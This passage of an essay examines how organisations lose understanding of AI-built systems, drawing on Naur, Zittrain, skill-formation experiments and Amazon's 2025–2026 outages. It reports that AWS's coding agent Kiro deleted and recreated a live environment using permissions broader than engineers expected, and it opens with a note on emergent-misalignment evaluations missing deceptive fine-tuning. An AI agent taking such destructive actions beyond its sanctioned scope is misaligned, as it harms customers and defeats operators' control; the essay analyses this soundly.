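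Both methods also depend on measuring the right thing. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models fine-tuned in two different ways scored zero on the eight questions researchers normally use to detect emergent misalignment, even though one kind of fine-tuning had changed how the models behaved on tests of discrimination and the other on tests of deception. Asking the same eight questions more times wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's trial users did see the fault, but they gave it good ratings.

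These methods probably make regressions manageable for a narrow task with answers that clerks can check, such as telling credit notes from invoices. They are much weaker for a general assistant, because its developers can't list everything people use it for. In that case, an expert's vague sense that something is off may be the only warning before release, and a company has to be willing to delay an update because of it.

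## What it costs an organisation to maintain a system it does not understand

Suppose the example company has repaired its invoice agent many times. It has added instructions, filters and payment limits, and a coding agent has written most of the program around the model. The agent works well. Then a new tax rule requires the company to hold back part of every payment for building work. The programmer who designed the payment limits has left, so someone else has to decide where that change belongs and what else it might affect.

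A company can run a system for years without understanding it. This lack of understanding costs money only when something breaks or has to change, so the expense is easy to leave out of a budget.

### What leaves with the programmers

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that code and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory. Programmers who have it can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why they wrote it that way. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. This understanding affects maintenance costs because many edits will produce the right behaviour today, but only some of them fit the design and keep the next change easy.

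One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers who wanted to extend it got the code, full documentation and advice from the group that wrote it. In several major cases, they proposed patches that would have ruined the design, even though the documentation discussed at length the features they should have used. The original group spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

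Another example is a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems the first group solved easily.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if it keeps producing useful results. Nobody notices until someone asks for a change. He thought a new team couldn't recover that understanding from documents alone and would usually do better to start again. His two cases from experience can't prove this. Banks still modify programs whose original programmers retired decades ago, so calling recovery impossible is probably too strong, though the work is slow and expensive.

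Part of the theory behind the invoice agent never existed. A new programmer could learn why the payment limit is €5,000 from someone who knew the reason, but has no one to ask why the model overlooks small type, because nobody decided that it should.

### How intellectual debt compounds

The title of Zittrain's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) names what accumulates when people rely on answers that work without knowing why. Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, compares machine learning to drug discovery. Chemists found aspirin in 1897, and an explanation of how it works followed in 1995. Such a discovery is like a loan because people get the benefits before they have the explanation.

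The debt becomes more dangerous when one system's output feeds another. In 2011 a biologist noticed two sellers on Amazon asking $1.7 million and $2.1 million for the same used book about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its own at 1.27059 times the first. Each round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268.

At that rate, a $50 book reaches $1.7 million after 44 rounds. Each rule made sense by itself, and anyone who saw both could have predicted the result. If the rules had been opaque models, nobody could have done that calculation.

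The invoice company could have a less visible version of this problem. Suppose it trains a fraud detector on last year's payments and treats every undisputed payment as legitimate. The credit notes that the agent wrongly paid are now among the examples of normal payments, so the detector becomes less likely to flag the next one.

A company with ten systems it does not understand has 45 pairs to test, and 1,013 groups of two or more. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet*, a guide to AI failures from a US research organisation, draws on Zittrain to argue that the necessary testing eventually becomes impossible. But most systems in a company never exchange data, so listing the ones that do would rule out most of the combinations. Zittrain proposes something similar for society, a balance sheet that records where people rely on unexplained answers. He would worry about a model that gives medical advice,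 but not about one that invents pizza recipes.

### Alchemy and a rounding error

Engineers who build the models have had the same worry. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with a speech that compared the field to alchemy because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. One of his examples came from an engineer whose model had stopped learning after another team changed how some underlying software rounded numbers. The model's error rate had jumped from under 25% to nearly 100%.

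Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, later reported the cause, which a colleague had pointed out. The model used Adam, a common training method that keeps a running average of how large recent corrections to the weights have been. The average starts at zero, so after t steps Adam compensates by dividing it by

1 − βᵗ,

where β is a setting that is normally 0.999. The new rounding turned 0.999 into 1, so Adam was dividing by zero.

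Recht therefore called it an ordinary software bug, less serious than two other examples in the talk, in which changing the order of some additions made training produce very different results. So the best story in the talk is weak evidence that models are mysterious and better evidence for Naur's argument. The team that changed the rounding evidently didn't know what the change would do to that setting, and someone who knew how Adam uses the setting could explain the failure in a sentence.

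### Cognitive debt

In 2026 programmers were debating this problem in code written by AI. Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, popularised the term "cognitive debt" for a team's loss of shared understanding of its own software. Others call it "comprehension debt". In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) relays Storey's distinction between three kinds of debt. Technical debt is past shortcuts in the code that make changes harder. Cognitive debt is people forgetting, or never learning, how the system works. Intent debt is documentation that doesn't properly record what the system is for.

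A team can have clean, well-tested code and still struggle to change it. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, describes a team that had to refuse a request because every change they tried broke something else. That sounds very much like Naur's dead program, except that the team that built it was still there.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks that for a lot of code, this lack of understanding doesn't matter. If a feature fetches some data and displays it, a programmer can try it, guess how it works and glance at the code to be sure. But when the core of an application becomes a black box, planning new features gets harder and work slows down.

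A programmer who never read the invoice agent's payment rules can still go back and read them, so the company can clear this cognitive debt whenever it is willing to spend the time. Programmers can't read the model's weights in the same way.

### What programmers learn with AI help

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at Anthropic on whether AI help makes programmers understand less. It recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions, while the rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then took a quiz without AI.

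The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper itself gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The AI group was slightly faster, but that difference could easily be due to chance. However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

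The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. A plausible reason for the gap is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. If the result holds, AI help did more damage to debugging than to the other skills tested, and debugging is the skill a human backstop needs most.

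The results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
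| Had it repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the people who had the assistant write everything saved only a few minutes.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and none of the participants' jobs depended on learning Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect today's agents to harm learning more because they require even less of the user, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A company that wants its staff to practise without AI may also have trouble enforcing this. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway.

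A manager may not notice that staff are losing the ability to work without AI. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied records of 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces and similarly argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one of them is learning from it, and that a test without AI can help tell them apart.

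### Review time and incidents

Developers do report large benefits. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do. Doing familiar work faster accounted for 45%, and taking on work previously beyond them for 36.9%. A study that measured only speed would miss the second benefit. Choudhuri also concludes that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to supply the judgement.

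But self-reports can be badly wrong. In 2025 the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to their effect today, but people may be no better now at estimating their own speed.

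Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and had 9% more bugs per developer. Their changes also waited 91% longer for approval, though this doesn't mean that reviewers spent 91% more hours reading them.

Cortex, which sells similar software, reported for 2026 that code changes per author had risen 20% in a year and incidents per change had risen 23.5%. Together these imply about 48% more incidents per author. DORA, Google's long-running survey of software teams, found in 2025 that AI use was associated with faster delivery but also with more changes that failed or needed rework.

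None of these three randomly assigned teams to use AI or work without it, so AI may not be the cause. Companies that adopted AI quickly may also have rushed in other ways. The figures don't separate failures in code that staff understood from failures in code they didn't, and measuring the effect of cognitive debt requires that comparison.

There are signs that work outside programming suffers too. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the company ActivTrak. After they adopted AI tools, their time on email and messaging more than doubled and their time for uninterrupted work fell 9%. People need uninterrupted time to work out how a complicated system behaves.

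### The outages at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, AWS's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an AWS service in December 2025. According to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026), engineers let Kiro make changes with little oversight, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. One engineer called the outage "entirely foreseeable". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the AI tools had the same permissions as a human operator, and that nobody else had to approve their changes.

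Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions) and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region was in mainland China. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's claim that there had been a second AWS outage. Even so, it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

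The two accounts of the cause are compatible, since the permissions were too broad and the agent used them to delete something. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made the same mistake but points out that in this case an agent did. The practical question for the engineers is whether they knew what Kiro could do, and by Amazon's own account Kiro's permissions were broader than they had expected.

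A separate dispute followed in March, after four serious incidents in one week on Amazon's shopping site. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and said safeguards for new uses of AI were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that, according to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting about the incidents.

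Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval rules for AI-assisted work, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need a senior engineer's approval for it. Wharton's account of extra senior reviews is therefore in dispute. Roytburg reports that, in an internal document obtained by CNBC, Amazon promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The only new approval rule Amazon has confirmed is the peer review at AWS.

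The outdated wiki is a good example of intent debt. An engineer who knew that part of the system well might have noticed that the advice was out of date, but Amazon hasn't published enough detail to show whether the engineer involved could have. Amazon also blamed its own systems for letting one mistake spread so far.

A timing fault in ordinary automation, not code written by AI, caused AWS's much larger outage in October 2025. The fault erased the network address of a major database service (Hall, 2026, *AI code quality*). Showing that AI makes outages more common would require comparing the number of failures per change with and without it.

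### Shortcuts that become normal

People can also get used to taking risks with a system they don't understand. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle returned safely each time, so engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed after a cold-weather launch, and all seven people on board died. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed their organisation's rules, and that no single decision had looked reckless to them.

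Brandwine's comparison with nurses who stop responding to false alarms rests on the same idea. It takes no carelessness for a shortcut to look safe. Suppose the invoice company has a daily check that prevents one serious mistake every 200 working days on average, and a busy clerk stops doing it. The chance that nothing goes wrong in the next 60 working days is

(1 − 1/200)⁶⁰ ≈ 74%.

Three out of four companies that dropped this check would go about three months without a problem, and many would conclude they had never needed it. Someone who knew why the check existed could object, but the person who introduced it may have left without passing on the reason.

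Pressure to adopt AI makes such shortcuts more tempting. Before the Kiro story broke, Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had changed its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. This correction is sensible because a usage target rewards people for handing work to an agent whether or not they can check it.

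### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were trying to control.

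MITRE notes that Boeing at first blamed foreign pilots for the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, although the pilots' manual hadn't mentioned the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. People outside an organisation can suffer as well. MITRE also describes the British government's use of voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for visa applicants. Officials didn't understand how often the system was wrong, and the employees who checked its results had too little training. The government cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

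This is unfair to the people blamed, and the organisation also loses information. If the invoice company disciplines the clerk who approved a bad payment, it may never ask why the agent proposed it, and the next clerk has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. Amazon took that risk when it used the phrase "user error", but it also changed who can reach production without a second person's approval.

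### On call for something nobody can explain

Software companies usually have engineers take turns being on call to fix failures, even at night. In *Ironies of Agentic AI*, Reinbold applies Bainbridge's argument to this job and expects agents to make it harder. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but Naur's factory system supports it. The fault-finders there were quick because they already knew the program.

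Slow recovery can cancel out the benefit of fewer failures. A company with 12 two-hour outages a year has 24 hours of downtime. If AI cuts the number to eight but each now takes four hours to fix, a report that counted only outages would show a one-third improvement, even though downtime had risen to 32 hours.

A rollback will still end many outages, but outages are harder to fix when there is no good version to return to or the agent has already deleted something.

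### Fewer beginners

Naur compared learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument, because reading isn't enough and a newcomer has to work alongside people who already understand the program. Companies have traditionally done this by giving junior programmers small repairs and having senior programmers review the work, but AI agents are now good at those repairs too.

Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 payroll data that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers kept their jobs. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of the fall. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) describes a similar disruption in Google Summer of Code, where experienced volunteers guide newcomers to open-source projects, and argues that mentors now matter more.

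If ten people understand a system and 15% of them leave each year without being replaced, about four are left after five years. The company saves on junior salaries from the first month but may not notice the missing experts until year four or five. It can't replace them quickly, because even an experienced programmer has to learn the system first. Assigning an apprentice to each important system would cost far less than losing the experts, even if an agent could do the apprentice's work faster.

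### Using things before understanding them

Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, rejected the comparison with alchemy. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. Aspirin relieved headaches for most of a century before anyone could explain how, and refusing to use it would have been foolish. Zittrain agrees that intellectual debt is often worth taking on.

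Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that the real problem was teaching. Someone who has run as many experiments as LeCun develops good instincts, but the work looks like magic to a newcomer.

Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1897, so every year of use adds to the evidence about it. But when a supplier replaces the model behind an invoice agent, some of the evidence about the agent goes out of date. The comparison with drugs therefore works best for a company that keeps one version for a long time and records what goes wrong with it.

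A stronger reply is that AI can now supply much of the understanding. A coding agent can read 200,000 lines of code, answer a newcomer's questions at any hour and write tests to check its own answers. Storey thinks AI used deliberately may make a team's thinking more visible. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the two people who got code from the AI and then asked it about that code scored well above the average for people without AI. An explanation of ordinary code is also easy to test by running the code, unlike a model's account of its own reasoning.

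AI can also find faults so rare that even a team that knew its code perfectly might never notice them. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that combines AI with mathematical logic to catch "one-in-a-million bugs".

Naur advised throwing away a dead program and writing a new one, which has become much easier. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of agents wrote every line of a program that imitates AWS on a developer's own computer. An emulator suits this approach unusually well because engineers can compare it with the real service. The invoice company has no such reference for its payment rules. It could rewrite the code in a day and then spend months discovering what other departments had relied on the old version to do. Sculley and colleagues warned about this kind of hidden dependence.

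### Which figures would settle it

A company that wants to know whether it is better off can add up

hours saved on writing − extra hours on review − extra hours on failures − hours spent relearning the system.

Suppose the invoice company's programmers save 60 hours a week by using AI and spend 20 more on review and 10 more on failures. They gain 30 hours a week, or 1,380 in a year of 46 working weeks. If the new tax rule then forces them to spend 2,760 hours working out how their system pays for building work, they lose two years of gains. Most companies could estimate the first three figures within a few months. The time spent working out the system may be zero for years and then be large enough to determine whether AI saved time overall, so a short trial will nearly always leave it out.

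Incident counts from a single company won't settle the matter either. If serious incidents rise from 40 one year to 50 the next, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. Detecting a 25% rise reliably takes about 280 incidents in the first year, which is the combined total for seven companies of that size. Companies would need to pool their records, including the number of changes, the hours until recovery and whether anyone on duty could explain the failed part before it failed.

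A company could measure how well its engineers understand a system with a monthly exercise. It would pick a part of the system at random, ask the on-call engineer to predict what that part will do with five unusual inputs, then run them. After a year or two, it could check from its records whether teams with poor scores take longer to recover from failures. To find out whether understanding is the cause, the company could choose half its systems at random and require programmers to explain each AI-written change to those systems to a colleague before it goes live.

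Naur's strongest claim is also worth testing. Researchers could ask the people who wrote a large program, and programmers who have never seen it, to make the same ten changes. Both groups would use the same coding agents, the best available. A second round of changes a year later would show whether the newcomers' first ten had damaged the design, as happened to the compiler. If the newcomers kept up with the original team in both rounds, losing the people who understand a program would matter far less than it did in 1985.
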